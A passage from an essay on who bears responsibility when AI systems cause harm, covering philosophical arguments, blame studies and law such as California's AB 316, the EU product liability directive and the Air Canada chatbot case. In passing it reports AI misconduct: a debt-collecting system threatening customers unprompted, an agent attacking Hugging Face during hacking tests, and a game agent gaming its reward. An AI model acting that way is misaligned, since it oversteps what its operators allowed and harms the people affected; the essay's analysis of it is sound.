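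In the tool analogy, the user both controls the tool and knows what it will do. A carpenter decides where the hammer lands and knows what a hammer does to a window. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

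The employee had less control and knowledge than the carpenter. But she decided to switch the system on and let it write to customers, and she could have known that such systems make mistakes. The dispute over who is to blame for what machines do is largely about whether this looser control is enough to make her, or anyone else, responsible for the letter.

### Many hands and a convenient scapegoat

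In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, mostly for reasons unrelated to how intelligent the machines are. She described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited in 2022.

One barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of "many hands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it using Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, in which a person is at fault for a harm if they caused it, their conduct made harm too likely, and the harm was of the kind their conduct made likely. With computers, different people often meet these conditions. For example, a programmer writes careless code that makes an accident likely, and a user presses the key that causes it. Groups make most of the decisions in both programming and using computers, and programmers reuse code that strangers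 wrote for other purposes.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the manufacturer had reused software from an earlier model, whose separate hardware safeguards had kept the software's errors from hurting anyone. The Therac-25 lacked those safeguards. The operators who started the treatments knew none of this.

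An AI agent involves even more people, including those at the company that trained the model and at the one that built a product around it. But blame doesn't shrink as the number of people grows. The philosopher John Ladd pointed out that holding one person responsible doesn't mean others aren't responsible too.

Bugs are another barrier, since developers can treat software errors as regrettable but unavoidable. The computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn objected to the word "bug" for this reason and preferred "programmer error". The word "hallucination", which people now use when a language model makes up a fact, has much the same drawback.

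Nissenbaum's third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. A 2018 piece in Communications of the ACM recalled a time when people blamed absurdly large property tax bills on "computer error". According to the encyclopedia, people find this excuse plausible because the computer is close to the harm while its makers are far away, because it does work that a person used to be responsible for, and because they readily attribute intentions to it. The excuse also tends to end the inquiry. Turkle's airline clerk used it when she told passengers that the computer had fouled up.

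The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies insist on their rights as owners while denying responsibility for the damage their products do, which Cooper and colleagues call "a free pass". (How far courts and legislators allow this is a question for the law.)

Nissenbaum wanted people to assume that somebody is accountable for a malfunction unless careful investigation shows that it was nobody's fault. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation, which seems right. A firm could send a customer a cheque for a letter its system sent by mistake and still not know why the letter went out, so the same mistake may happen to another customer.

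### Matthias's responsibility gap

In most of Nissenbaum's cases, a patient investigator could eventually find the people at fault. Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be nobody to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over the machine.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they work, in response to surroundings that their makers can't predict.
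3. People can't supervise many of these machines, because the machines have better information than their operators or work too fast.
4. Therefore neither the makers nor the operators have enough knowledge of, or control over, some of what these machines do.
5. Therefore it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for it.

Matthias added that society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

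One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. If there is a conference on the 34th floor for a week, the system learns to keep idle lifts waiting there, and unlearns this afterwards. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had altered its own settings since installation, so no one could have predicted the delay. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay doesn't show that anyone built it badly.

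In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

The argument makes moral responsibility depend on too much knowledge. The parents couldn't have predicted the gallop, but anyone who lets a robot teach itself to move around a flat can foresee that it may bump into people. The manufacturer could have limited its speed. People likewise blame a driver who races past a school, even though the driver doesn't know which child will step into the road.

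Matthias considers a version of this reply in a footnote. He says a statistic, such as the share of lifts that perform close to their best, doesn't guarantee that there will be no errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people rarely need a guarantee before they can be at fault. If the firm knew that three letters in a hundred would contain a serious mistake, it would know enough to have somebody check the letters.

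His argument also fits language models less well than it fits his lifts. A model's parameters normally stay fixed in use, so developers can test the same model that customers will get, but they can't test everything customers will ask of it. They therefore lack some of the knowledge that the carpenter has, more because the machine can be used in so many situations than because it keeps learning.

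Matthias's best example is probably a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms. A patient it wrongly diagnoses is harmed, but it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently, since without the machine there would be no diagnosis. The firm with the invoices has no such excuse, because nobody forced it to let the system send letters unread.

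So there can be harms for which no one deserves blame, but learning machines didn't introduce them. Matthias himself describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people put it down to bad luck and share the cost. The remaining question is how often learning machines cause harms of a kind nobody had reason to expect. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but it was testing its agents for hacking ability, so it had some reason to expect that kind of accident.

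### Makers and owners

In 2006, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems aren't moral agents, because they have no mental states and so can't intend anything. But she didn't think they were morally neutral like stones, because designers build their intentions into them. When someone acts with a computer, the designer's intentions, the way the system works and the user's intentions all contribute to the result. Anyone judging the act should therefore look at the designer as well as the user.

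This improves considerably on the simple tool analogy, which leaves out the designer unless the tool is faulty. It works well for a program that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. It is less complete for the threatening letter, because the designers intended the system to collect debts, and nobody intended it to threaten people who owed nothing. Blaming the designers for that means arguing that they were careless, which requires evidence about what they tested and could have expected.

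Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people design robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. She concluded that robots are property and that people should build, sell and talk about them as such. In her view, treating robots as persons would let their makers and owners escape responsibility and would divert concern from human beings. Bryson later regretted the word "slaves", because people can't hear it without thinking of human slaves.

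Her argument is mostly about how people ought to build and describe robots, so pointing to a robot that seems like a person doesn't refute it. But ownership is a less useful guide to responsibility than it was in 2010. The invoicing firm pays for access to the model that wrote its letters, but another company owns that model and can change it overnight. A carpenter who owns a hammer has nearly all the control over it, whereas control over the model is divided between its owner, who determines how it behaves in general, and the customer, who decides what it has permission to do.

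Bryson has since developed the argument with Chris Schmitz in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They argue that an AI system can't take the blame itself because holding someone responsible works only if penalties can deter them. People care about their jobs, money and freedom, and nobody can switch this off. Engineers can make an AI system respond to rewards, but they can just as easily remove the response or wipe the system's memory. Schmitz and Bryson think that calling the deletion of a faulty program a punishment makes about as much sense as holding a fly responsible by swatting it.

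An organisation that blames its software creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have assigned the blame to something that can't bear it. Schmitz and Bryson concede that the newer AI systems are too general and too independent for their use to count simply as tool use, but they deny that anything which isn't a tool must be a moral subject. They compare AI systems with the rules, files and procedures of a government office, which let its officials do much more but are never to blame for anything.

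They conclude that gaps in responsibility come from bad organisation, and that an institution which allows ethics sinks is negligent. Its staff must be able to verify that an AI system is working, although they needn't understand how it works. For example, if a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check whether each one is a real disagreement. This example is a little too easy, because the official would have to read both documents to find out whether the system had missed any.

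Schmitz and Bryson also warn against making a person responsible in name only. They borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a machine they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The employee with 400 letters to approve risks becoming one. If the firm gave her one hour to do thirteen hours of reading, most of the blame belongs to whoever set that schedule.

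Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain AI systems have become actors in society alongside people, states and businesses, with effects that can't be traced fully to any single human being. They are describing what these systems do and don't claim that the systems are persons. But the effects of a ministry or a bank can't be traced fully to one person either. This is called the problem of many hands, and the usual response is to ask what each person did and could have done.

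### Whether the gap matters

Peter Königs (2022) challenged philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps to specify more precisely when such gaps occur and to explain why they would be bad. He doubted that gaps would do the harm people expect.

Having to pay for the harm their machines cause, whether or not anyone was at fault, would make companies careful even if nobody could be blamed.

Besides payment, the customer may want to know how the harm happened, and to have somebody apologise and promise that it won't happen again. A firm can do all of this without finding a culprit, as a railway does after an accident that no one could have prevented. When there really is a gap in responsibility, the only thing missing is a person whom it would be fair to resent. Some people will feel this as a loss, especially after a death, but it isn't clear that society should give up useful machines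 to avoid it.

A stronger reason to worry about responsibility gaps that aren't real is that a company can escape both blame and questioning if it persuades people that nobody could have foreseen a harm. Under Nissenbaum's presumption that someone is accountable, the company would at least have to show that it had looked for the risk.

### The keeper and the dog

A person can be held responsible for what something else does even when that thing isn't a tool. When a dog bites a postman, people blame its keeper, though the keeper didn't choose the bite and may have been asleep at the time. The keeper chose to have a dog, knows or ought to know what dogs are like, and could have shut the gate. Many legal systems take a similar view.

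These reasons apply fairly well to AI agents. The firm chose to use one, could have learned how such systems go wrong, and could have kept it from sending emails. Under the analogy, the firm also can't excuse itself by saying that nobody decided on the threat. Nobody has to settle whether the system has a mind, since people hold keepers responsible without settling how much dogs understand. Schmitz and Bryson also deny that animals are moral agents, because people can't negotiate rules with them.

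Sabl (2001), in *False Frankensteins*, uses an animal for nearly the opposite purpose. He adapts a programmers' saying that a computer is like an ox. Told to plough straight ahead, it will go through the fence and into the lake unless somebody stops it. The ox gets into trouble by following its instructions too literally, while the dog acts on its own impulses. Both the farmer and the dog's keeper are to blame, the farmer for giving poor instructions and the keeper for leaving the gate open. A firm with an AI agent probably needs to instruct it carefully and also limit what it can do.

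The comparison fails when it comes to the developer. No company designed the dog's temper or can alter it remotely, so apart from the keeper and the breeder there is hardly anyone to blame. A model's developer did shape its behaviour, and usually knows far more about it than the firm using it does. Dogs also differ from one another, so one bad dog bites a few people at most. If a flaw in a model leads it to threaten people who have paid, it may do so for every firm that uses the model. Relying on the keeper analogy alone would therefore place far too little blame on the developer.

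### The master and the servant

When a firm tells an AI system to collect money it is owed, the system is more like a servant than a dog that bites someone unasked. Like a servant, it receives an order and has to work out how to carry it out. If a landlord tells a servant to get the rent from a tenant and the servant bullies the tenant, people hold the landlord partly responsible, because the landlord wanted the result, chose the servant, left the method open and gains from the money.

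All of this is true of the invoicing firm, so the servant analogy is better when the harm comes from how a machine carried out an instruction. It also explains why a vague order doesn't excuse the person who gave it. An employer who says "just get it done" leaves the method to someone else's judgment, and ought to have some idea how good that judgment is.

But the bullying servant deserves blame too, because he could have refused. If the system that replaces him can't be blamed, either his share of the blame passes to the landlord or nobody bears it. Schmitz and Bryson describe an arrangement close to the first possibility. The sociologist Max Weber thought an ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In return, civil servants who follow the rules bear little of the blame for what they do, and responsibility passes up to the elected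 politicians who gave the orders.

Even so, Schmitz and Bryson say, government works well partly because real officials aren't quite like this. They have different consciences, question instructions and occasionally talk to the press. If a thousand debt collectors received a cruel order, some would soften it or complain, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably all treat it in much the same way. An employer who replaces servants with software therefore loses a check on bad orders and has more reason to think about an order before giving it.

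### Sabl and the perfect slave

In 1960 Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves because he feared that they would come to dominate their masters. Sabl, a political theorist, thought this fear was backwards, because computers in 2001 did exactly what people told them. He called them "our perfect slaves". Since computers feel no pain, the usual moral objections to slavery don't apply to them. Sabl worried instead that owning slaves is bad for the owner's character, an objection that people rightly treat as minor when the slaves are human.

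Sabl takes part of this from Hegel, who thought a master loses touch with the world because he never has to work on it himself. Sabl's example is putting a list of names in order. A clerk who sorts cards by hand soon learns that it helps to divide them into two piles first. The programmer who writes a sorting program knows this and more. The user who picks "sort addresses" from a menu knows less than the clerk, and may not realise that sorting is difficult. This matters for blame because someone who doesn't know how a job is done is less able to foresee how it might go wrong.

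Sabl also thinks that people are tempted to treat their machines as companions, which is the reverse of the mistake made in slavery. Human slavery treats people as instruments, and it ends when others recognise the slaves as people. With computers, he says, the mistake is "the corruption of a perfectly good instrument" by the illusion that it is almost human. His remedy is to remember that a computer is a tool and to learn to use it well, as a craftsman does.

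Sabl finds a dilemma in Aristotle, who described the slave as a tool with a soul. If a slave can't reason, Aristotle's case for slavery might hold, but a master who teaches him to reason can't justify keeping him as a slave. Similarly, a computer that could really discuss justice with its owner would be too much like a person to be used for sorting addresses. Sabl also considers a machine that could reason but never assert itself, and thinks that building one would train its owners in cruelty.

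His description of computers is out of date, since they no longer take instructions only in crude artificial languages, and the invoicing system showed the initiative he said computers lacked. If anything, this makes his dilemma more pressing, because a machine that converses fluently encourages the illusion he warned about, whether or not it is someone who can be wronged.

The servant analogy may still be useful in an argument about blame, which depends only on the relation between a person who gives an order and something that carries it out with discretion, not on the servant's loyalty or resentment. But people who use the word "servant" will tend to attribute these to the machine too, so it may be better to say simply that the firm delegated the job.

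### Whom people blame

Experiments and surveys can show whom people blame, which may differ from who is really to blame. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imaginary cases, one in which a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which a computer rejected a qualified job applicant. Although the students knew how computers work, 83% thought computers could make decisions or have intentions. About 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible for the error, and it made no significant difference whether an expert, a junior employee or nobody was overseeing the computer.

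When the students blamed the computer, they nearly always pointed out that it had been part of the chain of events leading to the harm, whereas when they blamed people, they mostly said that those people had failed to do what could reasonably be expected of them. So some of the students who blamed the computer may have meant little more than that it caused the accident, though with so few of them it is hard to be sure.

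Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) tested whether the way an AI system is described affects who people hold responsible for its work. Their study followed arguments about who deserved credit for an AI-generated portrait that Christie's sold for about $432,000. In one experiment, participants read about an artwork that people had made with an AI system. Some read that the system was a tool the artist had used, and others that it was an agent that had created the work. Those who read the "agent" version saw the system as more like a person. They also assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system.

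The experiment shows that wording can change how readers divide responsibility for the same actions. It also suggests that calling a machine an agent does more than move blame onto the machine, since much of the shift was between two people. If the same holds for accidents, a firm that has misused an AI system would benefit from calling it an agent, while the company that developed it would benefit from calling it a tool. But readers judging an artwork in a short story have little at stake, and a customer in a legal dispute may not care what the software is called.

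Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of Americans over twelve months, and found twenty common ones, from tools to thieves. The metaphors became about a third more human-like over the year, by the researchers' measure. The metaphors people chose also helped predict how much they trusted AI. The researchers didn't ask about blame, so their study can't show whether people who compare AI to a friend would hold it, or anyone else, responsible for a mistake.

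Researchers also describe AI inconsistently. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 366 publications about generative AI in universities. It sorted them by how they mainly presented AI, and counted how often a word for AI came shortly before an action verb, such as "creates" or "supports".

| How the text presents AI | Descriptions of AI acting, per 100 texts |
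|---|---|
| As a tool | 119.2 |
| As a stand-in for the student | 89.1 |
| As a partner in conversation | 87.5 |
| As infrastructure | 75.4 |

Poudyal found that texts calling AI a tool describe it as doing more, and attributes this to their tendency to list what the tool can do. The counting is rough. The method accepts any action verb within a few words of "AI", so it could credit the AI with the writing in "AI tools help students write". Poudyal also did the coding alone. The figures are good evidence that the word "tool" doesn't stop writers from describing AI as active, but weaker evidence for the exact order of the four groups.

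No text in the collection assigned any responsibility to AI itself. But the phrase "responsible AI" appeared 83 times, usually with no explanation of who had to do what. Of 166 statements about what somebody ought to do, 33 named nobody, and only two named the companies that develop or sell the systems. This is Nissenbaum's problem again, here in the wording of sentences. When a university announces that "outputs must be verified", for example, it doesn't say who must verify them or give anyone the time to do it.

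None of these studies can settle who is to blame for the threatening letter. Even if every participant blamed the employee, that verdict might be unfair, because she had only an hour to read 400 letters. To judge her fairly, one would need to know what the firm had told her about the system's mistakes, whether she could have refused to approve letters she hadn't read, and what the developer knew when it sold the product.

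## How the law classifies AI: instrument, product or representative

A judge hearing the customer's complaint would want much the same facts, but would also have to decide which legal rules apply. That depends partly on what kind of thing the invoicing system is. US copyright law treats a machine as an instrument that somebody uses. New European compensation rules treat AI as a product, and American contract rules call certain programs agents. These classifications don't have to agree, because each rule settles a different matter.

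### A portrait of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A lithographic company copied it, Sarony sued, and the trial court awarded him $600 for the plates and 85,000 copies. The company argued that the US Constitution lets Congress protect only the "writings" of "authors", and that a photograph has no author because the camera just transfers the outlines of an existing thing to a plate.

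In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the photographer. Justice Miller defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Sarony had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted, so the camera gave visible form to his own idea.

The decision was narrower than people often suppose. Miller accepted that the company's description might be true of ordinary photographs, and that copyright might then not protect them, but on that question he wrote, "we decide nothing". Later courts were much more generous to photographers, but in 1884 Sarony was an author because of the choices he had made, not because he owned or operated the camera.

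Miller also relied on an English case from the previous year that is closer to how people use AI. The owners of a London studio had arranged for a group photograph of the Australian cricketers, sent an employee to a country town to take it, and registered themselves as its authors. The judges held that the employee was the author. One of them, Brett, defined the author as the person who was most nearly the "cause of the picture", meaning the person who had put the players in position. Someone who types a request into an image generator and waits looks rather like the studio's owners.

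### The cat with a human hand

The US Copyright Office applied this thinking to AI in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. One example was an image made from a long prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with detailed requests about light and focus. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand holding the newspaper in the picture. The system supplied these, much as the invoicing system supplied the threat.

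Many users revise a prompt dozens of times before they are satisfied. The Office compared this to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Holtgrave would object that his painter learned through such repetition to get the robot to paint what the painter had in mind. Photographs also complicate the comparison, because someone who takes two hundred pictures of a bird in flight and keeps one has left a lot to chance too. But the photographer picks the position, lens and moment for each picture, whereas the person writing a prompt decides the corresponding details only if the prompt mentions them and the system complies.

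The Office accepted that its conclusion might differ for tools that give users more control. It also accepted that people can own what they contribute, such as a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, later changes made by hand, or a creative arrangement of several outputs. The report gives the Office's view of the law and doesn't bind judges.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, made a claim almost opposite to Sarony's. He built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it had produced, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, his application described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The application named the machine as the only author and Thaler as the copyright owner.

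The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler lost every appeal. In 2023 the district judge called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025, holding that the Copyright Act protects only works "authored in the first instance by a human being". American law counts an employer as the author of what employees create in their jobs, but on this reading the employee must be human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without giving reasons. Refusing an appeal doesn't endorse the decision below, although Bomboy writes that the Court agreed with it.

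The judges ruled that a machine cannot be an author. Judge Millett wrote that the author could be the person who "created, operated, or used" an AI system. Because Thaler disclaimed any creative part in the picture, the judges did not decide how large a part that person must play to qualify.

Someone can be liable for harm caused by an AI system's output without being the output's author. Authorship depends on who determined the particular words or shapes, but a person can be negligent without determining them, by failing to take reasonable care. A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter may have to pay damages even though it didn't write the letter. Similarly, the invoicing firm would have a poor claim to copyright in a threat it had never thought of, but the customer could still complain that the firm had let a system send such letters unread.

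### An excuse California ruled out

Thaler said his machine had worked autonomously because he wanted it credited. A company facing a lawsuit might make the same claim to avoid blame. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, is meant to stop this. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The privacy group EPIC gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

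The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, says that AI systems "are tools used by human beings". The same analysis describes AI agents that work with little or no human oversight, and a program that learned a boat-racing game and, instead of trying to win, collected points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire. The committee meant that a court must look for a person or company to hold responsible, whatever the system did by itself. It plainly didn't mean that somebody steers these systems from moment to moment. This is a conclusion about liability, although the word "tool" makes it sound like a description of the machine.

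TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill, feared it would make companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case, and that defendants could still answer it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records amendments of 2 September meant to clarify this. The final text lets defendants bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault.

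The clause on foreseeability in the enacted law lets a company argue that its AI system acted unforeseeably. An earlier legislative analysis had said that the bill was meant to rule this argument out. A company still can't argue that the system acted on its own, but a good lawyer could recast much of that argument as a claim that no sensible company would have expected the system to do what it did. Matthias based his case for a responsibility gap on this kind of unpredictability.

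The opening is little help to the invoicing firm, because anyone can foresee that an unsupervised system will sometimes write to the wrong customer. The firm might do better to rely on the clause on other people's fault and show that the developer knew about the problem and said nothing. The law has no rule for how a court should divide the blame between the firm and the developer.

The Senate committee knew of no case in which a defendant had won by blaming the AI, so the law may change the outcome of few cases, but it saves plaintiffs from having to rebut that argument.

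Calling AI a tool can also protect the company that makes it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports on a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Perplexity's assistant visits them for a user. The federal law against hacking is concerned with access by a person. A panel of judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the computers. The judges compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, because Apple does not itself visit the websites that its customers open.

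The comparison with Safari is convincing when the user names the site and watches what happens, but less so when the user asks for the cheapest suitable kettle and the assistant decides which shops to visit. As in Epstein's experiment, calling the AI system a tool moved responsibility from its developer to the person using it. California legislators, however, used the same word so that developers could still be sued.

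### From careless people to defective products

A person injured by an AI system may find it very hard to show who was careless. The developer holds the records of how it built and tested the system, and the injured person may not understand them even if they can see them. Product liability avoids part of this difficulty because the claim depends on whether the product was defective.

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 that had left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the buyer's device or on a company's servers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

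An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. An explanatory recital at the beginning of the directive adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that results.

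In Matthias's example, a robot pet gallops into a small child. Under the directive, the manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody had programmed the gallop. People can reasonably expect a toy not to injure children, and the manufacturer chose to sell one that could change how it moved. The parents might still be at fault for leaving the robot switched on near the child, but the directive doesn't let the manufacturer pay the child less because somebody else contributed to the accident.

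The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, once the injured person has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that come from updates under their control. The developer of an AI system can keep changing it for years, whereas the simple tool analogy assumes that the maker's role ends once a sound hammer is sold.

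Some of Matthias's gap remains. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage. Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death and injury, including medically recognised harm to their mental health. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes at all. A customer who spends a week worrying about an unjustified legal threat, and pays a lawyer to answer it, has probably suffered none of these. They would have to rely on national negligence law or consumer law, and would again have to argue about the firm's conduct.

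### The airline's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims and doesn't set precedents for other courts, ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

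Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, lists what Moffatt had to prove: that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that he had proved all of this. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site, but it couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

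The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument was strange even if a chatbot is comparable to a servant, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The airline would probably also have lost if a desk clerk had given the same advice.

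But the tribunal called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" rather than treating it as a clerk, and saw no difference between its answers and a static page. This is much nearer to the medium analogy, with the airline as the publisher of everything on its site. Treating the chatbot as a clerk would have led to the same result, but the reasoning could matter in another case. If a chatbot promised a customer a free aircraft, a court that thought of it as a clerk could ask whether the customer really believed a clerk had the authority to make that offer. The publisher comparison doesn't raise that question, though a court could still find that it was unreasonable to rely on the promise.

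Sookman regrets that the tribunal said so little about why Air Canada had been negligent. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, though it could have explained how it had tested the program and argued that it had taken reasonable care. A company that uses a language model could make this argument and might sometimes succeed, since a false statement doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Sookman later added that the chatbot reportedly hadn't used AI at all. If this is right, a person had presumably written the wrong answer in advance, and the comparison with a static page was exact. The case would then offer little guidance on a model that generates a new answer each time.

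Older decisions had already held companies to what their computers did. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American appeals court held that an insurer's computer had bound it to renew a policy. The judges reasoned that a computer works only according to the information and directions its programmers supply. A later Canadian judgment adopted a passage from Sookman's textbook, which calls a computer program a tool of the person who uses it because the program has no will of its own. In his view, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the computer".

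This is a legal version of Lovelace's opinion of the Analytical Engine, and it has the same weakness. A language model's programmers didn't write its sentences the way the insurer's programmers wrote the rules for renewal. But the passage also mentions use, and that part still applies to language models. A company that uses a model to answer customers on its website intends them to act on the answers, even though it doesn't know what the answers will be.

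### Contracts nobody read

In American law, a representative who can make contracts for somebody else is called an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the judge-made rules, describes agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent may affect the principal's legal position while under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to act. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't consent, so it can't be an agent of this kind.

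Congress still used the word "agent" in the federal law on electronic signatures, which defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or another automated means, used to start an action or respond to one without anyone reviewing it at the time. This definition requires only the weakest kind of autonomy, so a program that reorders printer paper every Monday would qualify. The law's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies, trusts and government agencies, but no programs. An electronic agent is therefore closer to an instrument than to a representative, despite its name.

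The main rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, is that a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". State law is more explicit. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the invoicing firm's system offers a customer six months to pay and the customer accepts, the firm can't escape the agreement just by showing that nobody read the offer.

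These rules remove one objection to the contract, but they don't explain when a program's action is attributable to its user. In official comments quoted in TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, the drafters of the uniform act say that the intention behind an automated contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. Sookman's textbook uses almost the same words. The drafters' example is a system that reorders goods when stock falls below a certain level. Somebody chose that level, so the business's intention is easy to see.

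An AI agent told to "keep the office supplied" has no such number. It may buy three years' worth of envelopes because they are on sale. The uniform act's drafters foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and revise their own instructions, but they left the courts to decide what the law should then be. Companies have since made this a practical question. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf, and points out that the act applies to them even though they make mistakes.

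It would usually be fair to hold the firm to the order for envelopes, because it gave the system access to its account and a vague instruction, while the supplier had no way of knowing what the firm wanted. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the supplier may be able to recover its loss from the agent, but a program has no money. This gives courts a reason to hold a firm to contracts made by its software at least as strictly as to those made by its staff. They could make an exception where the supplier must have known that something was wrong, for example if an office of twelve people ordered ten million envelopes.

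### Machines as legal persons

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, which would let it own money, sue and be sued. The legislature wouldn't have to decide that the system had a mind, since companies are legal persons even though people don't think they feel anything.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also names land and bodies of water. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as company directors. The Idaho and Utah laws were clearly about more than AI, since campaigners elsewhere had been winning legal rights for rivers.

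The best argument for laws that deny AI systems personhood is that if a system were a person with its own debts, its developer could leave it with very little money to pay them. The California Senate committee quoted a legal scholar's warning that those who profit from AI might otherwise avoid liability for what they create. A legislature could require every such system to carry insurance, but the insurer would then be paying for the harm, and lawmakers could require the same insurance from the developer or user without making the system a person.

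Argentina may have taken a different course. In an interview reported by Infobae, Harari said that its government had authorised companies run by non-human entities, and he called for laws against AI personhood "for now". This is his description of the decision, and its legal effect depends on the official text. If an AI system ran a company, the legal person would be the company, as it is now, rather than the AI system, and creditors could claim the company's assets. The important details would be who owned the company, how much money it had to keep, and whether a human had to answer for its decisions as a director normally does.

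### Agents that exceed their orders

An employer isn't usually liable for everything an employee does. If a delivery driver takes the van on a private trip and hits a cyclist, the employer can often say that the driver was no longer doing the job. The California Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of rogue AI systems would try a similar argument.

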